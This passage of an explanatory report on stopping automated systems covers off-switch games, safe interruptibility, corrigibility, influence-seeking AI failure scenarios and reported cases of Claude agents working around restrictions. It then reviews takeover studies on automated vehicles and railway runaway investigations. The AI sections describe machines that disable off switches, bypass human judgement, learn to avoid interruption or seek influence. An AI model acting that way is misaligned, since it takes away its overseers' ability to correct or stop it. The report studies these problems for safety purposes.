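| 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −20 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 8.45 |
| Certain of +10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

When the system is 95% confident, a human error rate of 10% is just enough to make acting at once better than waiting. When it is 60% confident, waiting is better until the human is wrong about 43% of the time.

A robot can also be confident but wrong. If it computes a 95% chance of success when the real chance is 60%, it will act at once and lose 2 on average, whereas waiting for the fallible human would have gained 4.6. Designers cannot solve this by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that such a robot is easier to switch off but less useful, and that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

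Sometimes a machine should override the human. For example, it would be irresponsible to give an off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool in a driverless car. A drunk passenger in a driverless taxi poses a milder version of the same problem, as does a prankster who steps into the road and raises a hand to stop the car.

The proof rests on strong assumptions. The robot's goal has to be the human's benefit, which designers do not know how to specify fully. The game also has only one round, and the human's decision is the robot's only source of new information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, collect the information and decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

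*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops a further assumption by letting the human and the machine each see only part of the facts. Suppose, for example, that the robot's sensors establish that the action is worth +10 today, while the human knows only the original odds of 60 to 40. On those odds the action is worth −2 on average, so she will stop the robot, and she is right to do so given what she knows. Waiting for her decision then yields 0 and acting yields 10, so the robot bypasses her even though her reasoning is sound. A remote worker looking at a frozen camera image would be in the same position.

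### Machines that learn from interruptions

A machine can also learn to avoid its operators without reasoning about its off switch. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 10 for a trip across a yard and 8 for a longer trip around it. Staff stop the robot on half of its trips across the yard, and those trips earn nothing. Crossing the yard then earns 5 on average, so the robot learns to go around, where nobody stops it. If it could disable the stop button, it might learn to do that instead.

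In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) looked for learning methods that are safely interruptible, which roughly means that interruptions during training do not change what a system eventually learns to do. They proved that Q-learning, a common method, already has this property, and that Sarsa, a similar method, needs only a small change.

The difference comes from how the two methods estimate the value of entering the yard. Q-learning uses the best action available there, which is to carry on and earn 10, even on days when staff stopped the robot. Sarsa uses whatever action followed, so the stops lower its estimate to 5.

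The proof requires limits on how often people interrupt, since a robot that staff always stopped halfway across a yard would never learn the value of reaching the other side. It also assumes a working button, because it treats an interruption as something that forces the machine to change course. It therefore shows how to avoid teaching a machine to evade its operators, but not that a machine able to plan ahead and reach the button would leave it alone. Orseau and Armstrong extended the result to idealised learners of unlimited ability, but only in deterministic environments, where the same action always has the same effect, which is not true of a city street. The problem is harder when several machines learn side by side, because each can adapt to interruptions of the others.

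### Corrigibility

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues asked whether designers could write a goal that makes a machine accept correction. They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators intervene to correct it, despite the incentive to resist. Their test case is a system with a shutdown button. It should shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent or cause a press, and pass the same behaviour on to any new subsystems it builds.

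One proposal, utility indifference, gives the machine a bonus when it is shut down to make up for the reward it loses. Suppose a delivery robot's expected reward is 10 if it finishes its round and 0 if someone presses the stop button. Without a bonus, the robot gains 10 by blocking the button. A bonus of 10 for each press removes that gain. With a bonus of 8, the robot still gains 2 by blocking the button, and with a bonus of 12 it gains 2 by provoking a press, perhaps by driving erratically. The correct bonus also changes during the round, as the value of the remaining deliveries falls. Even the correct bonus gives the robot no reason to keep the button working if a repair would take time.

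Soares and colleagues found that no proposal met all their requirements and called the problem "wide-open". Researchers still work from these requirements, which Nayebi (2026) restates as five conditions, starting with shutdown on request.

According to *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, these results are straightforward consequences of expected utility maximisation, the rule of always choosing the option with the highest expected value. They apply to a real system only as far as it behaves as if it follows this rule. Nobody writes an explicit utility function for a large language model, which learns from text and from feedback on its answers, so testing is needed to find out how it responds to a stop order.

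Recent reports show that AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks by themselves, do not always stop at a restriction. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its Claude models had taken unintended actions during evaluations and internal use, mostly by working around a restriction. These incidents show that the behaviour occurs in practice, but they do not establish the motive in the off-switch game, because an agent may also carry on after misreading an instruction or treating a restriction as a technical fault to get past.

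### Could many systems fail together?

A single machine that ignores an order is usually a local problem, because people can cut its power or block its path. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described how the problem could become widespread. Training keeps whatever software scores well, and he argued that software that seeks influence would score well because good performance is a way to gain influence. It would behave as intended as long as that helped it gain influence, and people would give it more work. They would correct small failures, but if they did this well, they might never see a medium-sized failure that would warn them of a larger one.

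Eventually society would depend so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed at once. Christiano expects this failure to come during a shock such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems go wrong, which puts more systems in situations unlike their training, and those fail too, while frightened people make mistakes. He also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders issue an order, find that it is ignored, and run into the same problem when they try to respond.

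Brittleness and influence-seeking are different reasons a system might not stop, and the evidence for them differs. A brittle system fails because conditions have changed, and it can do so without having any goals. When many systems fail together for the same reason, engineers call it common-cause failure. Suppose a region has 10,000 automated machines, each of which fails on one day in 1,000. If they fail independently, about ten fail on a typical day, and a repair service that can handle 50 a day will practically never fall behind. If they all run the same software and meet the same unfamiliar condition on one day in 1,000, the average is still ten failures a day, but all 10,000 machines fail on the same day.

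The influence-seeking part is much more speculative. Christiano's essay describes a mechanism but reports no measurements, and he writes that he does not know how often training would produce such software. He also gives a reason for reassurance. Training changes software gradually, so the software may settle on roughly the right behaviour before influence-seeking becomes sophisticated enough to be an advantage.

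Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They expect ordinary safety engineering to handle most of the danger. These methods include fail-safes, circuit breakers that halt an operation when it crosses a threshold, duplicate components, and "least privilege", a computer security rule that gives each program only the access its task requires. When a job needs superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow tools for the fast parts while people keep control of the whole.

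Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that dangerous systems would fail early. A robot that took "get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible" literally might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down long before anyone gave it an important job. Their main example of market and regulatory pressure is self-driving cars. Cruise had a worse safety record than Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think poor safety helped to cause these failures, which is plausible, but their sample is only four companies (Cruise, Waymo, Uber and Tesla).

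*AI as Normal Technology* calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developers' intentions on a disastrous scale, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero. It proposes preparing for it mainly through resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and keep functioning. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts much faster AI progress, disputes both points in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It rejects the idea that control is enough without alignment, and objects to giving a risk low priority because it is speculative.

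Early testing should catch a fault like the paperclip robot's, which would show up on its first errand. Testing is less useful for finding brittleness across a fleet, because a trial of 20 vehicles in normal weather cannot show what 2,000 will do in a flood with the phone network down. It could also miss a system that behaves well only while it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a system's internals, but this helps only to the extent that people can interpret what they find.

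Common-cause failure also weakens layered safeguards against a misbehaving AI, as Dung and Mai (2025) argue. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this, warning that many applications built on one model would share its vulnerabilities, as computers running Microsoft Windows did when worms spread in the 2000s. They also leave military AI out of their argument and acknowledge that one AI agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause a catastrophe.

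Resilience may not be developed in time. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, find that AI is spreading through American infrastructure faster than anyone is learning to safeguard it, and expect people to have fewer chances to intervene as AI replaces staff. AI also depends on electricity, water and telecommunications, so a grid operator that relied on a remote AI service to restore power could lose the service in the same blackout. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence.

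Ordinary engineering can contain a correlated failure if someone pays for independent backups and keeps people in practice at running the service by hand. Without these measures, Christiano's scenario becomes more likely. Operators could check how prepared they are by disconnecting the shared software during a drill and timing how long the service lasts. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor, Narayanan and several forecasters from the camp that expects rapid progress jointly recommend keeping AI from controlling critical systems autonomously.

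### Driving software and language models that control robots

Little of the theory about off switches applies to the software in today's driverless cars. A typical driving system predicts how nearby road users will move over the next few seconds and compares possible paths for safety, legality and progress. These predictions don't include its own off switch, so the system cannot calculate any loss from being switched off, and the incentive in the off-switch game does not arise.

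The lesson about learning from interruptions applies more readily. If engineers retrained a car's software to reduce its calls to remote staff, it might learn not to call when it needed help. The car would then be harder to override, even if its software had no representation of an override.

General-purpose models differ because they can reason about their own shutdown, and they are beginning to control robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test in which models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a head camera. Each model practised every task five times, kept its notes and code, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt, but together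 the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry to stay in the washing machine.

Language models have quickly become better at controlling robots. In earlier tests by Anthropic, models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a separate, already trained controller. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second on the company's own index of robot-control software, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. It also finds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

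Language models' slowness is a serious obstacle to using them to drive. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, notes that they pause for a long time between commands and may be less reliable than established robotic systems where safety is critical. If a model took five seconds to choose its next command, a car at 30 miles per hour would travel 67 metres in that time. A more practical design would let the model choose destinations and tasks while conventional software drove the car and, as in runtime assurance, took stop orders directly.

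Artificial Analysis measured skill, and none of its ten tasks involved an order to stop. Researchers could test stopping with the same robot and one of the same tasks, watering every plant in a room. They would give the order after the first plant on some runs and just before the last on others, then count how often the robot stopped. Lost messages and misheard words should be equally common at both points. If the robot stopped less often when it had nearly finished, the likelier explanation would be that its goal of watering every plant interfered with following the order.

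## Experiments on people who supervise automated vehicles

Even when a machine follows every order, someone has to notice trouble and give the order in time. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why people find this hard. Its examples came mainly from process plants, such as chemical works, where operators watch automatic controls and take over when something goes wrong.

### The ironies of automation

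Designers often automate a job because they think the human operator is unreliable. They then leave that operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest.

Taking over from automation requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator brings an industrial plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge pointed out that an expert who has spent years only watching may have become a beginner. When that person has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, and they don't know what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to an alarm has no time to do this.

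Citing experiments on vigilance from around 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is not qualified to check those decisions.

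Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand briefly in every shift, or giving them simulator practice. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. Her last irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators rarely get to intervene.

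Her paper bases its argument on other people's studies and gives no figure for how much skill a person loses in a month or a year. Driving experiments have mostly measured how long a person takes to start driving again after doing something else, which is easier to measure than skill loss.

### Taking back the wheel

In these experiments a car drives itself until a situation arises that it cannot handle, then signals the driver to take over. Takeover time runs from the signal to the driver's first deliberate action, which researchers usually define as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way. The time budget is how much warning the driver gets before the car reaches the problem.

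*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found no takeover time that holds in general. In an earlier analysis of 520 cases, the average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ran from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The table gives some of the results collected in the review. The first four rows come from one experiment and the last two from another. The standard deviation measures how much individual drivers varied around the average.

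| Driver | Activity before the request | Situation | Average takeover time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | None | Urgent, light traffic | 2.58 s | 0.97 s |
| Younger | None | Urgent, heavy traffic | 3.52 s | 1.17 s |
| Younger | Phone conversation | Urgent, heavy traffic | 3.66 s | 1.24 s |
| Older | Phone conversation | Urgent, heavy traffic | 3.56 s | 1.10 s |
| Younger | Reading | Not urgent, light traffic | 3.61 s | 1.79 s |
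| Older | Reading | Not urgent, light traffic | 4.33 s | 1.84 s |

Heavy traffic delayed the younger drivers' responses by almost a second, and a phone conversation in that traffic added only another 0.14 seconds. Age made little difference in the first experiment but added 0.7 seconds in the second.

Average response times are a poor guide to how much warning to give, because a minority of drivers take much longer than the rest. If the times of the younger drivers who were reading follow a lognormal curve, as lopsided data like these often do, one in 20 of them would need about 7 seconds to begin steering or braking. Researchers commonly test a 7-second warning, which would leave these drivers reaching the obstacle just as they touched the controls. They might respond faster in an emergency, since people tend to take longer when they have more time.

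*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out that the quality of a takeover depends on how well the driver understands the situation as well as how fast they respond. In a 2013 experiment at 120 kilometres per hour, drivers given 5 seconds' warning took over after 2.1 seconds on average. Those given 7 seconds took over after 2.9, which still left them more time to manoeuvre. The experimenters recommended at least 7 seconds' warning, though even then drivers understood poorly what was around them.

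Liang and colleagues compared the warning times that different experimenters recommended with the takeover times those experimenters measured. On average, drivers took 2.65 seconds to take over, and the recommended warning gave them another 6 seconds after that. A company that quotes only takeover times therefore leaves out most of the time a driver needs, which comes after the driver first touches the controls.

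Recommendations for how early a car should ask its driver to take over range from 5 to 15 seconds. At 120 kilometres per hour a car covers 500 metres in 15 seconds, so to give the longest warning it would have to recognise from that distance that it was going to need help. A driver who sees nothing wrong may treat a very early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict how long its particular driver will need and add a margin, although they say this idea needs further testing.

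Takeover quality is hard to compare across experiments because researchers have not agreed on how to measure it. Liang and colleagues counted 38 indicators. One is the shortest time to collision, which a driver can improve by braking abruptly, but this is less comfortable and may endanger the car behind.

Takeovers in real cars look faster. Four manufacturers recorded 1,143 of them, with an average time of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the 520 cases. The manufacturers' drivers were probably test staff whose job was to watch the road, so the figure is weak evidence of how quickly a commuter reading the news would take over. Commuters may also not realise how unprepared they are. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a study at Macquarie University in Australia in which people using automated driving overestimated their awareness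 of the situation and recognised hazards more slowly than people who were driving.

Researchers at Newcastle University studied people supervising a real automated lorry from a remote workstation. According to the university's *Distractions significantly delay remote drivers’ reaction time* (2024), a reading task slowed the supervisors' reactions by an average of 5.3 seconds when the lorry needed help, and their decisions on whether it should go by 4.2 seconds.

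### How many vehicles one person can watch

A remote supervisor usually looks after several vehicles. Earlier estimates of how many one person could manage ranged from two to 12, partly because researchers mixed the tasks of watching vehicles and helping them. Adam Bogg and Stewart Birrell of Coventry University separated the two tasks in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025).

The 24 participants each supervised fleets of three, five, seven and nine simulated cars in separate 15-minute trials. One 50-inch screen showed videos of all the cars' drives around a simulated Coventry. Next to each video, participants saw a text message from the car, a timer showing how long it had been stationary, and a coloured border showing the car's own assessment of risk. The cars stopped from time to time, usually for ordinary reasons such as a red light. About once every ten minutes, each car also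 made a longer stop designed to tempt the participant to step in. The car might display a request for help, stay put after the light turned green, or give no reason for stopping. Participants only had to decide whether a car needed human help and, if so, hand it to an imaginary colleague.

Participants understood the situation best when supervising five cars and monitored best with five to seven. They coped with nine for a while without a significant drop in performance. With only three, they tended to micromanage, mistaking ordinary stops for problems and calling for a driver when the car didn't need one.

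The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026) reports these results accurately in its analysis of a bill that would require one remote worker for every five driverless taxis. Coventry University's press release, *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), says that performance "dropped considerably" with nine cars, which does not quite match the results. The research paper deserves more weight than the press release, but Bogg and Birrell chose their sample size to detect a small to medium effect, so they could have missed a smaller drop.

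The experiment only indirectly supports a staffing rule for people who assist or drive cars. Someone who also had to solve each car's problem would probably manage fewer than five cars. The experiment also doesn't show that Waymo has too few remote staff, because those staff only answer requests. This means that nobody is watching for problems that a car fails to report.

The same experiment suggests that a supervisor might miss such a problem anyway. A second paper on it, *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), reports that participants stepped in 92% of the time when a car requested help and held back 94% of the time when it did not. Following the car's messages this closely is sensible if they are right, but it makes the supervisor a weak check when they are wrong.

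Bogg and Birrell also tested a warning, a border that normally turned amber once a car had been stationary for ten seconds. In one late event in each trial, they left the border unchanged, expecting participants to overlook the stopped car. Instead, participants stepped in more often, whether or not the car needed help. Bogg and Birrell think the amber border reassured people that the car was aware of its situation. This reassurance prevented pointless interventions but also discouraged some useful ones. The event without a warning was always a car's last in the trial, so the difference may partly reflect how people behave after 15 minutes of watching.

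Participants were also more likely to call for a driver the longer a car stood still, whether or not the car needed one. More than half of the unnecessary calls were for cars that were picking up or dropping off passengers, which participants could not see from the forward-facing camera. Several participants asked for a view inside the car.

### Driving through a delay

Remote driving adds a delay between what happens on the road and what the driver sees, and another between the driver's action and the vehicle's response. Researchers have not agreed on how much delay is acceptable. *Operating in the Unknown* (Jernberg and Andersson, 2025) cites earlier studies in which some researchers considered any delay over 170 milliseconds harmful and others accepted 500 milliseconds for simple tasks at low speed. Continuous driving with a delay above 700 milliseconds seemed impossible to all of them.

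Researchers disagree partly because they measure delay differently. Some report only the delay they added, while others report the total time from turning the wheel to seeing the result on screen. Waymo's figure of 150 milliseconds covers one direction only, so it cannot be compared directly with either measure.

In *Driving Through the Network*, Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026) had 25 participants drive a simulated car past obstacles such as roadworks and a faulty level crossing. They added 100 or 300 milliseconds of delay and compressed the video at two levels. The equipment already had a delay of 413 milliseconds, so the total was about 500 or 700. Participants could drive at these delays, but they averaged only about 20 kilometres per hour.

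Participants corrected their steering more often with the longer delay. Their crash rate was 2.29 times the rate with the shorter delay, but crashes were so rare that the data are compatible with anything from a drop of about a third to a more than sevenfold increase. Compression had no reliable effect on crashes. Heart rates rose with both longer delay and poorer video, but participants' own workload ratings barely changed except between the best and worst conditions. A remote driver saying they feel fine is therefore weak evidence that they could handle more work.

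Trautmannsheimer and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments. In one, a delay of 150 milliseconds made no significant difference to driving, while a delay of 300 milliseconds clearly worsened it on a course of traffic cones but was often tolerable in simpler, slower tasks. In the other, heavy video compression lengthened reaction times, though people noticed the picture getting worse before their performance fell. These experimenters degraded the video but did not cut it off. Without video, a driver could do little except send a stop command.

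*The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) also found that when people steered a small mobile robot, speed and accuracy first fell significantly at delays between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Together, the findings suggest that control in demanding manoeuvres starts to worsen at delays of around 200 to 300 milliseconds, and that slow, simple driving tolerates longer delays.

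Remote drivers may not realise that a delay is affecting them. Jernberg and Andersson tested 114 people in three simulator experiments with total delays between 74 and 289 milliseconds, and did not tell 88 of them that the delay would change. Only three of the 88 mentioned a delay, and two of those three raced cars in online competitions. Others blamed tiredness, stiff brakes or an over-sensitive steering wheel. The 88 adapted their driving about as well as the people who knew. In a fourth experiment, 18 people in a laboratory drove a real vehicle on a test track 36 kilometres away. Most noticed something when the delay was 495 milliseconds, but one noticed no difference.

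The delay on real mobile networks is rarely constant. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Human Responses to Network Latency in Level 4 Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, tested a poor connection with an average round-trip delay of 300 milliseconds, random variation of up to 100 milliseconds either way, and the loss of 2% of data packets. Six trained staff drove 51 passengers in a simulator while another car cut in front of them. On the poor connection, the drivers made more large steering movements and crossed lane markings about 60% more often, even before the other car appeared. Afterwards they looked around less than on the good connection, when they should have been checking for the next hazard. The experiment cannot separate the effects of delay, variation and lost data, and six drivers are too few to generalize to other remote drivers.

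### Safety or somebody to blame

If people are this slow and distractible, companies may be keeping them as supervisors so that they take the blame when something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for the failure of an automated system that he or she barely controlled. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases was Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion afterwards was about pilot error.

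The pattern also fits a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car struck and killed a woman crossing the road. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had failed at her job, but that job was to monitor a car that seldom required her to intervene, a task Bainbridge had described 35 years earlier as beyond human ability.

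Elish's argument is about who gets blamed, and a person who is unfairly blamed can still make a system safer. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) defends the human contribution, arguing that engineers treat the variability of human behaviour as a defect even though few of their own solutions would work without it.

Designers of control rooms reply that supervisors often fail because they get poor information, which better design can fix. Bogg and Birrell propose that a car confirm when it is behaving as planned and stay silent when it is unsure, so that silence prompts the supervisor to look. However, their results show that a reassuring signal can also discourage people from intervening when a car needs help. Han and colleagues propose displays that predict where the vehicle will be when a command arrives, and commands such as "change lane" in place of continuous steering, but they have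 not yet tested whether these help.

Better displays can help a person understand a scene faster, but a collision may still happen before they can respond. Participants took 13 seconds on average to respond, according to Coventry University, which is usually fast enough for a supervisor deciding what to do about a stationary taxi. A car moving at 30 miles per hour would cover about 175 metres in that time. If a company makes a remote worker responsible for preventing that car's next collision, the worker will be blamed for something they had no means to prevent, however good the screen. Bogg, Birrell and two colleagues make a similar argument in *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* (2026). They note that some commercial plans have one person supervising more than 30 vehicles, and argue that some remote roles should be restricted or avoided altogether.

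### What simulators leave out

Bogg and Birrell's trials lasted 15 minutes, whereas Bainbridge expected attention to fail after 30. The trials were also busy, with stops designed to tempt the participant coming about every 67 seconds when there were nine cars and about every 200 seconds when there were three. Experiments this short and busy cannot show how well people keep watch through months of quiet shifts.

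Repeating a course also distorts results. Jernberg and Andersson's participants drove the same course several times, and one admitted to braking where earlier laps had taught them to expect a car. That makes people look better prepared than they would be on an unfamiliar road. Unfamiliar equipment has the opposite effect, so the experiments could overstate or understate how well people perform. Experienced remote operators might also do better, since most participants in these studies had never done the job. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues recruited mainly around a university, and their participants' average age was 27.

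Some of Jernberg and Andersson's participants were so upset by a simulated child running out from behind a bus that they missed the next event, even though nobody could be hurt in the simulator. The researchers suspect that a real child would affect a remote driver more.

All these experiments used road vehicles or small robots, so they are a poor guide to supervising a ship or a metro line. A ship's supervisor has to notice trouble much further ahead than a driver does, and may have to do so after hours without incident.

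The largest gap in these experiments is emergencies that happen at the same time. When people supervised nine cars in Bogg and Birrell's experiment, each car stopped on its own schedule. A power cut or a flood could stop all nine at once. If a supervisor took 13 seconds over each, the last car would wait nearly two minutes for the supervisor to decide whether it needed help, and longer to get help.

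## Accident investigations: trains that could not be stopped

Experiments on supervisors rarely include a machine that has stopped responding altogether. Accident investigators have reconstructed three such cases on railways, largely from the trains' data recorders. In Yokohama, Japan, the train had no staff on board. In Tasmania, a driver was controlling the train by radio from beside the track. In Western Australia, an ore train that normally had a driver in its cab ran away after the driver had climbed down to secure it. Wires, relays, air valves and conventional software controlled the trains, none of which used machine learning.

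### Yokohama: eight seconds in the wrong direction

At 8:15 pm on 1 June 2019, a five-car train with 25 passengers was due to leave Shin-Sugita station, at one end of Yokohama's Kanazawa Seaside Line. It set off backwards and hit the buffer at the end of the track about eight seconds later. The crash injured 17 people, 12 of them seriously. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) traces the accident to a broken wire.

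Two wires signalled the direction of travel to the train's motor controllers. One carried current on outbound trips and the other on inbound. In the first car, the outbound wire rested on the rough edge of a steel rail, and vibration wore through its 0.4-millimetre-thick insulation. Within the hour before the accident, the wire touched the steel, short-circuited and burned through. Inspectors had recorded the train's wiring as good 11 days earlier, but they could not easily see that part of it.

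The break had no visible effect at first, because the motor controllers kept the last direction they had received whenever neither wire carried current.

1. The wire broke during an outbound trip. The controllers kept "outbound" in memory, and the train reached the far terminus normally.
2. The train turned back. The inbound wire was intact, so the controllers switched to "inbound" and the train returned to Shin-Sugita.
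3. The station's computer ordered the train to switch to outbound. That turned off the current in the inbound wire, but none could flow in the broken outbound wire, so the controllers kept "inbound".
4. The train reported to the station that it was set for outbound. This report came from a different pair of wires, which selected the driving desk at the front of the train and were working properly.
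5. The station's computer found that the report matched its order, and 14 seconds later it told the train to depart.

The designers originally planned for the train to report the actual state of its direction wires. They changed this because a train that slightly overshoots its stopping point has to edge backwards, and its direction wires then don't match the station's order. The change prevented a false error message in that situation but also hid a real error.

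Three other safeguards failed to prevent the crash. The train detected backward running by comparing its movement with the signal in the direction wires, so the broken wire disabled this check as well as the direction command. A second system stopped trains that ran too far towards the buffer, but it relied on an antenna in the car that was supposed to be leading, and that car was now at the rear. The train hit the buffer 86 millimetres before the antenna would have reached the protected section. The buffer itself could stop a braking train at up to 10 kilometres per hour, but this one arrived at 25, with more than six times the energy, and its motors were still pushing.

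The override failed because nobody noticed the problem. Two dispatchers were watching the line's trains and could stop any of them remotely, but their displays gave no warning until the emergency brake came on after the collision. A driver on board would probably have felt the train move the wrong way. If the train accelerated steadily, a driver who started braking after four seconds, slowing the train at 1 metre per second squared, would have stopped it after about 14 metres, with 10 metres to spare.

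The motor controllers and the wiring layout each had a good record elsewhere, and the danger came from combining them. On ordinary Japanese trains, the controllers' memory was harmless because the command to apply power could not reach the motors unless a direction wire was live. The line's older trains had similar wiring to the new ones, but their controllers had no memory, so a broken wire would have left the trains standing still. The operator and the manufacturers held 63 design meetings without considering that a direction wire might break. The operator thought the train's builder was responsible for the safety of the whole design, while the builder thought each supplier was responsible for its own equipment.

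Six other Japanese operators ran unattended trains at the time. All of them compared several direction signals and kept the train still if the signals disagreed.

### Tasmania: a remote control that stopped working

On 21 September 2018, a driver in Railton was loading a cement train of about 1,100 tonnes belonging to the freight operator TasRail. The driver stood outside the train and used a radio transmitter to move two wagons at a time under the silos. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found that the trouble began when the train overshot its mark by about 20 centimetres and the driver flicked the direction control straight from forward to reverse.

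The rapid movement almost certainly caused the equipment to register both directions at once, which triggered the emergency brake. The equipment then stopped responding to the driver. It released the brakes, applied and released them twice more, and left them off. The track sloped gently down towards the main line, and at 8:46 am the train began to roll.

The driver commanded full braking. When that failed, they switched off the transmitter, tilted it and removed its battery, each of which should have made the train brake. They also recalled trying the emergency stop switch. All these methods depended on the same receiver on the locomotive. The receiver was supposed to apply the brakes if it lost contact with the transmitter, but it kept them released until the derailment broke the train's air pipe.

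The transmitter's screen had shown only that it was trying to connect, so the driver's commands probably never reached the train. The automatic braking that should have stopped the train when the connection was lost also failed. Nobody was on board, and a common-cause failure had disabled every means of stopping the train from outside.

The control centre received no automatic alarm because its tracking system did not cover trains in yards. The controllers learned of the runaway when the driver phoned. They hoped the train would stop on a rising stretch of track before the port city of Devonport, but it only slowed to 34 kilometres per hour. By then a manager had told a worker in Devonport to use two sets of points, the movable rails that direct trains from one track to another, to send the train into a dead-end siding, away from the main line and several more level crossings.

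The train passed through 13 public level crossings with its headlight off and nobody to sound its horn. It reached 87.5 kilometres per hour on track with a limit of 60. At ten of the crossings, warning lights were meant to start flashing 20 seconds before a train arrived, but at one they gave only about ten seconds' warning because the train was going too fast. Police sent 20 units to clear people out of its path. After 23 minutes the train hit the end of the siding at 47 kilometres per hour and slid about 60 metres into a public area, where debris from a fence slightly injured two pedestrians.

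The ATSB judged that the response was prompt and effective, but that its success was not assured because it depended on the experience of the people present. TasRail had no detailed checklist for a runaway. The controller on duty did not know they had access to the locomotive's live position and speed, so another manager read them out from a computer in a nearby room.

Investigators never reproduced the fault, and the remote control equipment had kept no record of its own. The fault could still be one that recurs, but too rarely for tests to catch easily. TasRail had introduced this version of the equipment about seven months earlier and had loaded around six trains a day since then, or roughly 1,300 in all. If the fault occurs once in 1,300 loadings, testers would need about 3,900 loadings for a 95% chance of seeing it, which would take nearly two years at TasRail's pace.

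Earlier versions of the equipment had worked for about 19 years without causing an accident. TasRail treated the new version as a like-for-like replacement, although its design had changed. According to the ATSB's *System safety in focus following Devonport cement train runaway and derailment* (2022), the equipment had several readily identifiable safety problems.

### Western Australia: brakes that released after an hour

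The third train belonged to the mining company BHP. It had four locomotives and 268 wagons of iron ore, weighed about 42,500 tonnes and was nearly three kilometres long. ATSB's *Runaway and derailment of loaded ore train M02712* (2022) explains how its brakes held it on a slope for an hour and then released.

On a conventional freight train, air pressure in a pipe along the train keeps the brakes off. If the pressure drops, the brakes come on, so a burst pipe stops the train. BHP had added an electronic system in which a cable carries the braking command to a small computer on each wagon. The computer applies that wagon's brakes while the pipe stays full of air. All the wagons brake at the same time, which shortens the stopping distance and reduces the strain between them.

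At 3:38 am on 5 November 2018, a cable connector came apart near the front of the train. The electronic system applied the emergency brakes, and the train stopped on a downhill slope of 1.5%. The wagons behind the break lost power from the cable, so their computers switched to batteries.

The design followed an American industry standard that required these computers to shut down after an hour without power or contact with the lead locomotive. This saves the battery when, for example, a train is parked. When a computer shuts down, it hands control of the brakes to the conventional air system. Because the air pipe was still full, that system released the brakes.

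The driver could have prevented this by moving the brake handle to its emergency position before leaving the cab. That would have emptied the pipe, and the air system would have held the brakes on. BHP's instructions required this step, but BHP had not clearly explained why to its drivers, and nobody checked that they had done it. This driver left the handle where it was and walked along the train in the dark, setting handbrakes on one wagon after another.

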